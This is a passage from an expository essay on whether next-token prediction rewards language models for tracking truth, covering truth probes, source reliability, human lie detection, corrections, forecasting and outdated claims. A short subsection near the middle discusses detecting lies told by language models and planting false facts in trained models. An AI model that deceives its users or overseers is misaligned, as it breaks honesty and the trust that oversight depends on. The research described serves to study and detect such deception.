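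Transformers also contain a normalization step, which rescales each vector to a standard length. After a true pair, the vector contains little besides the prediction for the second subject, so rescaling strengthens that prediction. After a false pair, leftover terms make up much of the vector's length, and the network spreads its probability more widely. The researchers prove that, in this construction, a linear classifier can separate true pairs from false ones at the first attribute only after normalization. The network acquires this truth-like feature even though no one has labeled any statement true or false.

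When training could adjust every part of the network, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, learning had two phases. The network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of examples, and for a while it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. A truth probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the network became less confident after false pairs. This order makes sense because a network can't check claims against facts it hasn't learned.

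The feature also emerged at ρ = 0.999, though later. At that value, knowing T saves only about 0.01 bits per example, so a very small reward can be enough for the feature to emerge. When every example was true, the feature didn't emerge in this version. Transformers with up to nine layers, trained on pairs of short English statements, went through the same two phases.

### Tests in pretrained models

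The researchers then tested Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, the model gave the correct completion of the next statement a probability 4.55 times lower than after true ones. If the next statement is true, this adds about 2.2 bits to the loss. Shifting the activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones made the correct completion more likely, even after false statements. This suggests that the model uses this feature rather than merely containing it.

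These prompts were lists of blunt falsehoods, and such lists are rare on the web. The test shows that a pretrained model can estimate how accurate a text is and use that estimate to predict what comes next, but not how much it does so on an ordinary page with one or two errors.

The team also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They gave each version several factual statements in a row, and the statements before the last one were either all true or all false.

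| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Truth probe score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two phases are much less distinct here, because the probe score rose while the model was still memorizing. The researchers suggest the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the feature builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer mechanism can therefore produce such a feature, but it is probably not how Pythia does so.

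### Do errors cluster in real text?

The argument depends on whether false claims occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on documents in which annotators had labeled whether each event happened. Of the 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same document would be certainly false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

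Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) instructed annotators for *MAVEN-FACT* to judge events from the text alone. An event is labeled certainly false if the text presents it as not having happened, usually with words such as "did not" or "prevent". The label therefore does not mean that the author was wrong. In one example, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The stop is labeled certainly false, though the sentence may be entirely accurate.

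When a document attributed a claim to someone in it, the annotators were supposed to label the claimed event only as possible. Some of those claims may be mistaken, but Ravfogel and colleagues discarded everything without a definite label.

The documents are another problem. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes them as introductions to Wikipedia articles about major events. Almost a third are about military conflicts. An article about a failed siege will mention several things that didn't happen, which could explain the clustering without any errors.

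The corpus figures are therefore not evidence for the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. The hypothesis is still plausible, since people differ in how much they know, but testing it would require a large set of documents whose claims someone had checked against other sources.

### Agreement with the majority

In the toy data, the correct attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, and the network has no other way to identify it. If most of its training examples gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, it would store Sydney and infer that a page naming Canberra was unreliable.

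A predictor can even benefit from sorting authors into groups without representing which group is right. Suppose 70% of authors assume that a country's largest city is its capital, and the other 30% know the capitals. Given only these shares, a predictor has an average loss of 0.88 bits on what an author gives as the capital of Turkey. If the author has already given "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, it can predict "Ankara", and if the author has given "Sydney", it can predict "Istanbul". This removes the 0.88-bit loss without requiring the predictor to represent what the capitals really are.

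An author's record on other subjects could provide the missing information. Suppose a fifth of authors show by their answers to less confusing questions that they are well informed, and 95% of them write "Canberra", compared with 30% of everyone else. Only 43% of all authors then write "Canberra", but a predictor that recognizes the well-informed ones can expect "Canberra" from them, which saves 0.22 bits per mention. Such a predictor represents what reliable authors think separately from what most authors think. The reliable authors are right on this question, but if experts shared a misconception, their opinion would be as misleading as everyone else's.

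### Truthful personas

An author's style can also indicate reliability. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful authors share features such as a formal tone and agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to recognize this group, which they call a truthful persona, and use it to connect true statements on unrelated subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy data contains no differences in style, so their results show that checking facts can be enough to infer reliability.

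Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a small assistant model, on the TruthfulQA questions. A linear classifier given only Alpaca's activations on the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with at most about 70% accuracy. Since Alpaca had not yet answered, the researchers think the classifier probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human raters. The training and test questions had no facts in common, and training on ordinary trivia did not help, so the model seems to have learned whom to imitate rather than the answers themselves.

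As the researchers acknowledge, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could have achieved part of this gain simply by learning to answer "no" more often. On misconceptions from a different data set, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on untruthful answers had a clearer effect, lowering the score to 30.7%.

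The same paper includes a more controlled experiment with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same expression might equal 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction, and every equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents usually used the true meanings of all operators and others usually used the false ones. A small transformer trained on this text predicted that a truthful agent would use the true meaning of an operator that the agent had never used before. In another version, each of the main agents was truthful about different operators, so there was no consistently truthful group. When trained on this version, the transformer predicted that even the most truthful of the new agents would use the false meaning.

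Linear probes could recover both the true answer (with at least 92% accuracy) and the false one (at least 79%) from the activations, whichever agent's name came first. So a model may still compute the right answer when it predicts an unreliable author, just as Maia-2 represented threats that weak chess players overlook.

However, the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, and swapping the labels would produce the same kind of data set. The transformer therefore learned which agents agree with each other, but could not have learned which of them were right.

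### Sources that proved reliable

A model's estimate of a source's reliability could affect what it retains from that source during training, as well as how it predicts the text that follows. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people meaningless aliases. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions, such as "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers, and those with the second never did.

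In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions, all of them correct. One third began with the first of the earlier strings, one third with the second, and one third with a new string. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions began with the string that had marked reliable definitions before, so it had become more inclined to absorb statements from one source than from another. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because there were no questions to predict.

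The effect was small, though it grew with model size. When the string was 95% reliable, the model relied on it more than on whether a particular definition fit the answers. The researchers found an exception they could not explain. When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with the string that was new in the second stage. They tested only toy data.

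Slocum and colleagues mostly did not find the same effect when they planted false facts in a trained model. They rewrote the planted documents so that the claims came from famous people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody in particular, and the model absorbed the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model absorb the claims less well on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with each other mattered much more than who seemed to be speaking. However, famous names had never been a perfect guide to which statements would help the model predict other text, as the random strings had been.

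### When a web address is enough

A web address can replace much of the checking if the model has seen enough of the site. Suppose the model can tell from the address that 90% of the site's authors belong to the careful group in the first example. Working out which group an author belongs to then saves at most 0.08 bits per claim, compared with 0.17 bits when the groups are equally common. The model still needs the facts to predict what a careful author will write.

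Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models can learn to use such a marker without help. They mixed text about invented people with seven times as much junk, which reduced the models' capacity to store facts about those people 20-fold. The reduction was only twofold when the text about people began with a special token, like "wikipedia.org" at the start of a Wikipedia article. But that text was useful to the models because its invented facts were repeated, so a marker could help models learn a site's repeated falsehoods just as much.

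Standard training text doesn't include web addresses, so a model normally has to recognize the source from the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding the site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and omitting it for the rest. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels, such as full addresses, can speed up training considerably, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial text, that models trained with such labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from short passages, though they caught up on longer ones.

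Style and address are least useful where reliable and unreliable authors write in the same place and in the same way, as in comment sections. Two commenters on the same article may sound equally confident, and a predictor can then tell them apart only by checking their claims.

A model that has learned which sources are reliable may not use that knowledge when it answers questions. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 assistant models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news outlet had given a particular figure. The outlet's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models moved from their first answers, and its popularity had about twice as much. Newer and larger models were better at favoring more accurate figures, but no better at favoring reliable outlets. Models showed better judgment in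 some respects when they were asked to rate the outlet first, so at least part of the problem was that they didn't use what they knew.

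## Predicting lies and persuasion

A model can predict what a misinformed author will write from the author's false belief alone, but a liar's text depends on both what he believes and the false story he tells. A man who has hidden money from his wife avoids talking about the bank, keeps his story about his salary consistent, and changes it when she finds an account statement. Information about the money helps predict when he will do each of these, so even false text may reward a model for representing the truth.

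### A suspect's interview

Suppose the police find a man's fingerprint inside a warehouse after a burglary and interview him, at first without mentioning the print. If he is innocent, he left it on an ordinary visit. Suppose also that half of such suspects are guilty, that suspects behave as the table shows, and that each answer depends only on guilt and chance. The last three columns give the average loss in bits for predictors that know these rates.

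| What the suspect does | If guilty | If innocent | Ignoring earlier answers | Inferring guilt from earlier answers | Knowing whether he is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says he was at home that night | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Says he has been inside the warehouse | 30% | 80% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Changes his story on seeing the fingerprint | 70% | 10% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Confesses | 60% | 2% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

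Knowing that the suspect is guilty doesn't help to predict the alibi, because an innocent man would give the same one. It helps with the other three answers, and saves about 0.8 bits in total. A predictor that has only the transcript can save about 0.2 bits by estimating from each answer how likely he is to be guilty.

A confession may also include details, such as how the burglar got in. If there were four equally likely ways, knowing the right one saves another two bits. But much of a false story can be predicted from its earlier parts. Once the suspect has said he spent the evening watching a film, the film's plot predicts his next few answers better than the burglary does.

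Psychologists call holding back evidence in this way strategic use of evidence. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), such methods can raise people's accuracy at distinguishing lies from truths from chance level to about 70%. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception. Next-token prediction most rewards inferring what a liar is hiding when the text contains either one.

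A verdict is less informative about what happened than a true confession. If a jury convicts an innocent man, the court report still reads "guilty". Predicting that word requires modeling what the jury will believe, and the truth matters only as far as it affects the jury.

### The truth as the liar sees it

A liar's own beliefs help to predict what the liar will say and do, even when those beliefs are wrong. For example, a mother who mistakenly thinks her son started a fire might falsely tell the police that he was at home with her, then panic when they mention a witness. A predictor that knew the son was innocent, and assumed that she knew it too, would wrongly expect her to answer calmly.

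Predicting her therefore requires keeping her belief separate from the facts. Language models can do this at least in simple stories, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces the internal steps they use to track a character's false beliefs.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt notes in *On Bullshit* that, on some accounts, a true statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, used a similar definition to build a collection of texts. They asked people to argue for a given statement, such as that camels store fat in their humps, and to report what they believed. Someone who believed the humps hold water but argued that they store fat counted as deceptive, even though the humps do store fat.

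The researchers then tested whether classifiers and language models could tell the deceptive arguments from the sincere ones. Accuracy was close to chance in both German and English, and larger language models did not do substantially better than smaller ones. The models were instructed that the author's intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but they often judged accuracy anyway, sometimes poorly. Mistral-7B, a small model, called one argument accurate because it explained how camels store water in their humps, which in fact store fat.

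Mutual information is symmetric, so the number of bits a text provides about whether its author is lying equals the number of bits a predictor would save on that text if it were told whether the author is lying. If nothing in these arguments distinguishes the liars, a predictor that is given the side the author is arguing will do no better when it is also given what the author believes. The researchers suspect that persuasive writing hides deception, because liars and debaters use the same techniques. They caution that lies with higher stakes may leave more traces.

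Some lies don't affect the rest of the text. If a 43-year-old man gives his age as 39 on a dating profile, and nothing else on the page depends on his age, a model can't infer his true age, and knowing it wouldn't help predict any later token. A model can still learn that people on dating sites tend to understate their age, but that is a fact about the people who write profiles.

### Indifference to the truth

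A liar has to have some belief about the truth, but much persuasion doesn't require one. Frankfurt calls this kind of speech bullshit, and Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, quotes his description of its essence as "indifference to how things really are".

A company that sells an untested pill might write the same advertisement whether or not the pill works, in which case knowing whether it works would not help predict the text. Suppose half of the company's advertisements are for students and half are for retirees, and each promises either better concentration or better memory. If 85% of those for students promise concentration and 85% of those for retirees promise memory, knowing the audience reduces uncertainty about the promise by 0.39 bits. This text is easier to predict from what the audience worries about and is willing to believe than from pharmacology.

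Knowing the facts helps predict some propaganda, but not all of it. If a ministry always triples the number of enemy tanks its army has destroyed, a predictor can use the true count of 40 to predict an announced count of 120. But if the ministry picks whatever number will encourage the public, the true count doesn't help.

The line between lying and bullshit is not sharp. Frankfurt later accepted that advertisers who don't care about the truth may still know that a claim is false. Some people also bullshit carefully, such as a politician who avoids a question by reciting accurate statistics about something else. Predicting those statistics takes knowledge of the facts.

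Text that tries to sell or persuade makes up nearly a fifth of web tokens, so writers' indifference to the truth could seriously limit the argument from lies. But even advertisers who don't care whether their claims are true usually state the correct price.

### How well language models detect people's lies

Because mutual information is symmetric, studies of lie detection also give a rough idea of how much a predictor could gain. Suppose that lies and truths are equally common and that a judge is right with probability a. The text then contains at least

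1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about whether the author is lying. It may contain more, since a better judge might notice things that this one missed.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on transcripts of court testimony, descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked, and hotel reviews. About half the texts in each collection were deceptive. The model received up to ten labeled examples from the same collection before each judgment.

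Hazra and Majumder's *To Tell The Truth* (2023) used transcripts of 150 games from a 1950s television show. Three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and four judges questioned them and voted for the one they believed. The impostors could lie, while the real person had to answer truthfully. But wrong votes earned money for all three, so the real person had a reason to be evasive too. In one game, a judge asked the real contestant about a boat trip to England, and she replied only that she hadn't gone by boat because she got seasick.

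| Text | Judge | Accuracy | Guessing | Minimum information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court testimony | GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50% | 0.27 |
| Hotel reviews | GPT-4o | 74.5% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Descriptions of people | GPT-4o | 55.7% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Game show | GPT-4 | 39.3% | 33.3% | 0.01 |
| Game show | Human judges | 41.3% | 33.3% | 0.02 |

GPT-4 got its 39.3% on the game show when it first labeled each answer for signs such as half-truths and contradictions with the known facts. Without this step, it scored 34.7%. Even with the labels, it got only nine more of the 150 games right than guessing would on average, which could be luck. The human judges, unlike GPT-4, could see and hear the contestants.

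The two high scores may overstate how well models detect lies. The labels on the court transcripts came from trial outcomes, so a model could do well by recognizing testimony that juries tend to disbelieve. In the hotel collection, the genuine reviews came from travel sites, while paid workers wrote the fake ones for the study. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) warn in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* that this difference in origin may inflate accuracy. About a quarter of the 289 reports they examined used this collection.

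Loconte and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 lie-detection classifiers from 25 years of research and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, which provides at least 0.18 bits of information per statement. Researchers had trained most of these classifiers on labeled lies. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for an answer, did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. Testing a classifier on a different data set lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points. Only 12.5% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

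Without labeled examples, current assistants are little better than chance at detecting lies. Markowitz and Levine gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 700 statements from interviews, trials, reviews and descriptions of people. The models were right 54.6% of the time, and people are typically right about 54% of the time. But 59% of the statements were true, so a model that called everything true would have scored higher. Averaging the models' accuracy on truths (about 61%) and on lies (about 45%) gives 53%.

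Markowitz and Levine also prompted the models with seven theories of deception, and in half the tests added relevant passages from the research literature. The passages did not affect accuracy. The choice of theory mainly changed how often the models labeled statements true, which was 88% of the time with one theory and 32% with another.

These tests measure how an assistant answers when asked whether a text is deceptive. A base model might infer more from the same text but use it only to predict the next words, just as the chess models represented threats that they predicted weak players would miss. Low detection scores are therefore weak evidence about what a model represents. They do suggest that next-token prediction gives little reward for working out whether an author is lying when the text is a single statement with no evidence or confession after it.

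### Lies in games

Games with secret roles or plans are closer to the suspect's interview, because later events can reveal the lie. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and try to avoid discovery while the others look for them. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model read transcripts of human games and identified the mafia significantly more often than chance.

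In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then write their moves in secret. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports on games in which players marked their own lies and the messages they suspected. Players told 45 lies to other people. The recipients suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people, but only five of the 162 were lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

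*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method that uses more than the wording of such messages to detect lies. It identifies the deal a player is proposing and uses a program that evaluates positions to estimate what each side would gain. The paper reports that this method detects human deception with high precision, while a language model flagged many true messages as deceptive. If a friendly offer would leave the recipient's territory undefended, the board is better evidence of a lie than the tone of the message. A model that had to predict the sender's next move would benefit from the same analysis. This is good evidence that knowing the situation helps to predict liars, but the language model in the comparison did not have that analysis.

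### A model's own lies

Researchers also try to detect lies told by language models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that a model's deceptive outputs leave traces in its activations. This is weaker support for the argument from human lies, because a model that contradicts its own answer may have learned that answer from honest text. The answer could then be present in its activations without the model having inferred anything about another person. A model that lies on instruction may also only be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility of a feature that separates true statements from false ones, whether or not the model produced them. Such a feature could help a model predict human liars, but using it to detect an assistant's lies would not establish that the model uses it to predict human ones.

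## Corrections, rebuttals and disputes settled later

A liar may confess, but most people who write something false believe it and never retract it. Sometimes other people object, as when a reader replies that a post is wrong, a journal publishes an erratum, or users downvote a comment. If false claims draw more objections than true ones, a model that distinguishes false claims from true ones can better predict the text that follows.

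### A post, a reply and a fact-check

Someone writes on a forum that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A reply objects that the wall is far too narrow, and a fact-checking site later rates the claim false. Suppose that half of all such claims are false, that true and false claims are worded alike, and that the first reply disputes 30% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. A predictor that can't distinguish true claims from false ones has an average loss of 0.67 bits on whether the first reply disputes the claim. Distinguishing them perfectly lowers the loss to 0.58 bits, a reduction of about 0.09 bits per reply.

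Knowing whether a claim is true helps more in predicting a fact-check than in predicting replies. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look doubtful, so suppose that 80% of the claims they rate are false and that 95% of their ratings are right. Knowing the truth then saves 0.49 bits in predicting the rating. But if only one claim in a thousand gets a fact-check, the average saving is 0.0005 bits per claim, less than a hundredth of the saving from replies. Under these assumptions, ordinary arguments in comment sections reward knowledge of the facts far more than professional fact-checking does.

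The order of the text also matters, because to predict a reply to a claim, a model has to judge the claim before anyone has objected. The heading "Five myths about China" already marks the claims below it as false, so a model can predict the rest of the article without knowing anything about the Great Wall. Predicting a vote score printed after a comment rewards some judgment of the comment, but readers also vote for jokes and for opinions they share.

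Nobody objects to most of the false claims in this example. A claim that the first reply does not dispute is still 42% likely to be false, compared with 50% before the reply. A model that treated silence as agreement would learn many of the errors.

### Whose belief a correction records

A correction expresses its author's belief, just as the claim it answers does. In the example, knowing the truth saves 0.49 of the 0.78 bits needed to encode the fact-checker's rating, but knowing the fact-checker's opinion saves all 0.78, because the opinion determines the rating.

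Corrections tend to come from people who know more about the subject, so they help a model learn what informed people think, but informed people can be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A doctor who corrected a patient for suspecting an infection would often have been mistaken, because a bacterium causes many ulcers. A model trained on medical writing from 1975 would still get a lower loss by predicting the doctor's correction.

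That dispute ended when antibiotics cured patients. Reports of the trials depended on what happened to the patients, regardless of what their doctors had expected. Next-token prediction rewards modeling the truth over expert opinion only in disputes that an event or a measurement settles this way. Even then, a later textbook may only repeat what its author has read about the trials.

### Retracted papers

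Scientific journals withdraw claims formally, which makes retractions easier to count than replies on a forum. Retractions are rare. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, collected 34,073 articles from eight MDPI journals. Three of them, or about one in 11,000, had titles starting with "RETRACTED:". Other publishers may retract more, and the count would miss a retraction that the title didn't mention.

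Thelwall then tested three open-weight assistant models without internet access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention on social media. The journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

| Model | Retracted papers it identified |
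|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

The models had retained something about the retractions, since they wrongly called an ordinary paper retracted in only about 0.06% of their answers. All three identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match. But the reasons they gave were usually wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data. The journal's notice instead stated that the paper misdescribed the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials.

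These results may understate what the models learned. The models often answered that nothing in the abstract indicated a retraction, as if the task were to search the text for a notice. A model may also be unable to report a retraction without treating the paper's conclusion as true. A retraction reflects the judgment of editors, who may withdraw a paper for misconduct even when no one has shown that its conclusion is false.

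The test suggests that the models had learned a few retractions as separate facts rather than inferring them from apparent flaws. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the research methods of ordinary articles, they reported such errors in more than half of the articles from every journal, and Gemma did so in at least 97%. If the models had inferred retractions from such errors, they would have called far more papers retracted. They did give the right answer in eight of nine cases when they had the full text and the article's title began with "RETRACTED:".

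### Training on claims marked as false

A correction usually repeats the claim it denies, and training on denied claims can still make a model believe them. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that presented false claims but were labeled as false. The model still came to believe the claims, and the labels weakened its belief only for the most blatant falsehoods.

The way the loss is computed may explain this. If a sentence such as "The document below is false" introduces a document of 500 tokens, nearly all of the loss comes from the document itself. A model can lower that loss by learning that the document's claim is likely after such a warning or that it is likely in general, and both lessons fit the labeled documents equally well. Only other text, in which people deny the claim or take the truth for granted, can favor the narrower lesson. There may be very little such text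 about an obscure claim, but a blatant falsehood conflicts with much more of what the model has already learned.

In informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that plainly stating that a document was false did little to stop models trained on it from believing its claims. Belief fell significantly when a credible expert called the claims false, or when the text came with the name of a known fiction author. The expert's denial was about as long as the plain one, so length doesn't explain the difference. gabeorosan guesses that models handle these framings better because they resemble text from their earlier training.

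Many replies on the web also differ from such labels by including the right answer and a reason for it. Predicting a reply about the Great Wall being too narrow to see from space requires some information about the wall and about eyesight. A model should therefore learn more from these corrections than from a bare warning, although neither experiment tested a natural exchange between a poster and a critic.

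### Text about events after the training data ends

People writing before an event can only say what they expect, while reports written afterwards follow the outcome. Suppose that 90% of columnists predict that the favorite will win an election, and that favorites like this one win only 60% of the time. To predict the next column, a model should give the favorite's name a probability of 0.9. To predict the winner's name in a report after the vote, it should give the favorite 0.6, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. If it used the columnists' 90% instead, its average loss would be 1.42 bits. Using the rate of belief therefore increases the loss by 0.45 bits here, unlike in the Rome and New York example.

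Ordinary pretraining offers this reward less often than it might seem. Developers shuffle the documents, so a model may read the result before it reads the columns, and once it has seen a few reports, it can recall the winner instead of forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in testing, where a model can use memory to answer questions about events that happened before its training data ends, so its answers reveal little about its ability to forecast. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a research synthesis by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in forecasting scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes.

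Text about events that happened after the training data was written is the clearest test of whether a predictor has learned how the world works. No author in that data knew the outcome, so repeating what authors believed helps only as far as they could foresee it.

The test is possible even for events long past if the training data ends early enough. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a base model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how well a model trained on this text predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The loss per byte was higher for events after 1930, with an especially large increase for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

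The training data accidentally included some later text, and the model had learned details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This may have made the events of the 1930s and 1940s look easier to foresee than they were. The loss is also only a rough measure of foresight, because it covers every word of a description, including new names and inventions. A model could predict well which countries would go to war and still have a high loss on the name of a general. Levine and colleagues plan to test whether larger models predict later events better. A positive result would be more direct evidence that scale improves knowledge of the world and not only memory.

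Modern models also lose accuracy as their knowledge ages. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark built from daily news, where accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar decline from month to month in a model further trained on forecasting questions drawn from news.

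### Language models against skilled forecasters

Human forecasts are a standard for judging how much of the future was foreseeable. Metaculus has repeatedly given the same questions to its professional forecasters and to bots, its term for automated systems built on language models. The scores below, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), compare a team of the best bots with a team of professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

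| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

By summer 2026, the two teams were practically level. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still held the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot was in first place in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

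ForecastBench, another test of this kind, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a baseline from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a stake in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because both sides answered the same questions in the same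 season.

A good forecasting score can also come from copying people. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters receive the current market price, which sums up what traders believe. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 11. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, none did clearly better, including the leading AI system and the superforecasters. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, used a different method. It estimated that the leading models added almost nothing to the price in 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, with no improvement as models grew. In the one round with public human forecasts,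 superforecasters added about ten times the firm's threshold.

A system can get better at matching human forecasts while getting worse at predicting events. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a prompt for GPT-4.1 that Metaculus had optimized to bring the model's forecasts close to those of its human community. The new prompt matched the community better than the original did, but it earned an average of 2.76 points on about 350 live questions, compared with 4.71 for the original. The paper lists several possible reasons, such as outdated community forecasts, but none has been tested.

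Training on outcomes has worked better. The same synthesis reports that Foresight-32B, a model trained on how past questions turned out, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training (the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better). Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger but did not have this training, scored 0.211.

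The leading systems in these contests have all had training beyond that of a base model, and most also search the news and combine several forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one such system, which matched superforecasters on already settled ForecastBench questions but trailed the market on a harder set. In a live test, removing its access to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. Its accuracy therefore depended heavily on current reporting, as well as on what its models had learned from predicting text.

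## Outdated claims and the date a text was written

A columnist's wrong election forecast stays on the web, and so do many statements that were true, or that nearly everyone believed, when they were written. Some went out of date because the world changed. "The president is Herbert Hoover" was true in 1930 and false by the end of 1933. Others went out of date because opinion changed while the world stayed the same. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light waves traveled through a substance called the luminiferous ether. This idea dominated scientific thought, according to MIT Technology Review's *Scientific History and the Lessons for Today's Emerging Ideas* (2012), but the ether never existed. Doctors likewise used to blame stress for ulcers that bacteria were causing.

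### One opening, three dates

The table gives typical ways in which an author might have completed the same opening in three different years.

| Opening | 1880 | 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president of the United States is | Rutherford Hayes | George Bush | Joe Biden, then Donald Trump |
| Starlight reaches us through | the ether | empty space | empty space |
| The main cause of stomach ulcers is | acid | stress and acid | a bacterium |

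To complete the first opening, a predictor needs the date of writing and a timeline of events. For January 2025 it needs the exact day, because the office changed hands on the 20th. For starlight and ulcers, it needs a second timeline of what people believed and when they changed their minds, because no event changed the facts about light or stomachs. This second timeline is less precise. In 1990, an article in a specialist journal might have named the bacterium while one in a family magazine still named stress, so the predictor also has to account for who is writing.

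Some passages depend on both the world and the opinion of the time. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether and found almost no effect. To predict their measurements, a language model has to represent a world without an ether, but to predict how physicists explained the measurements over the next 18 years, it has to represent that most of them believed in one.

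If d is the date of writing, an ideal predictor's probability for the next token is

P(next | text) = Σ P(d | text) · P(next | text, d),

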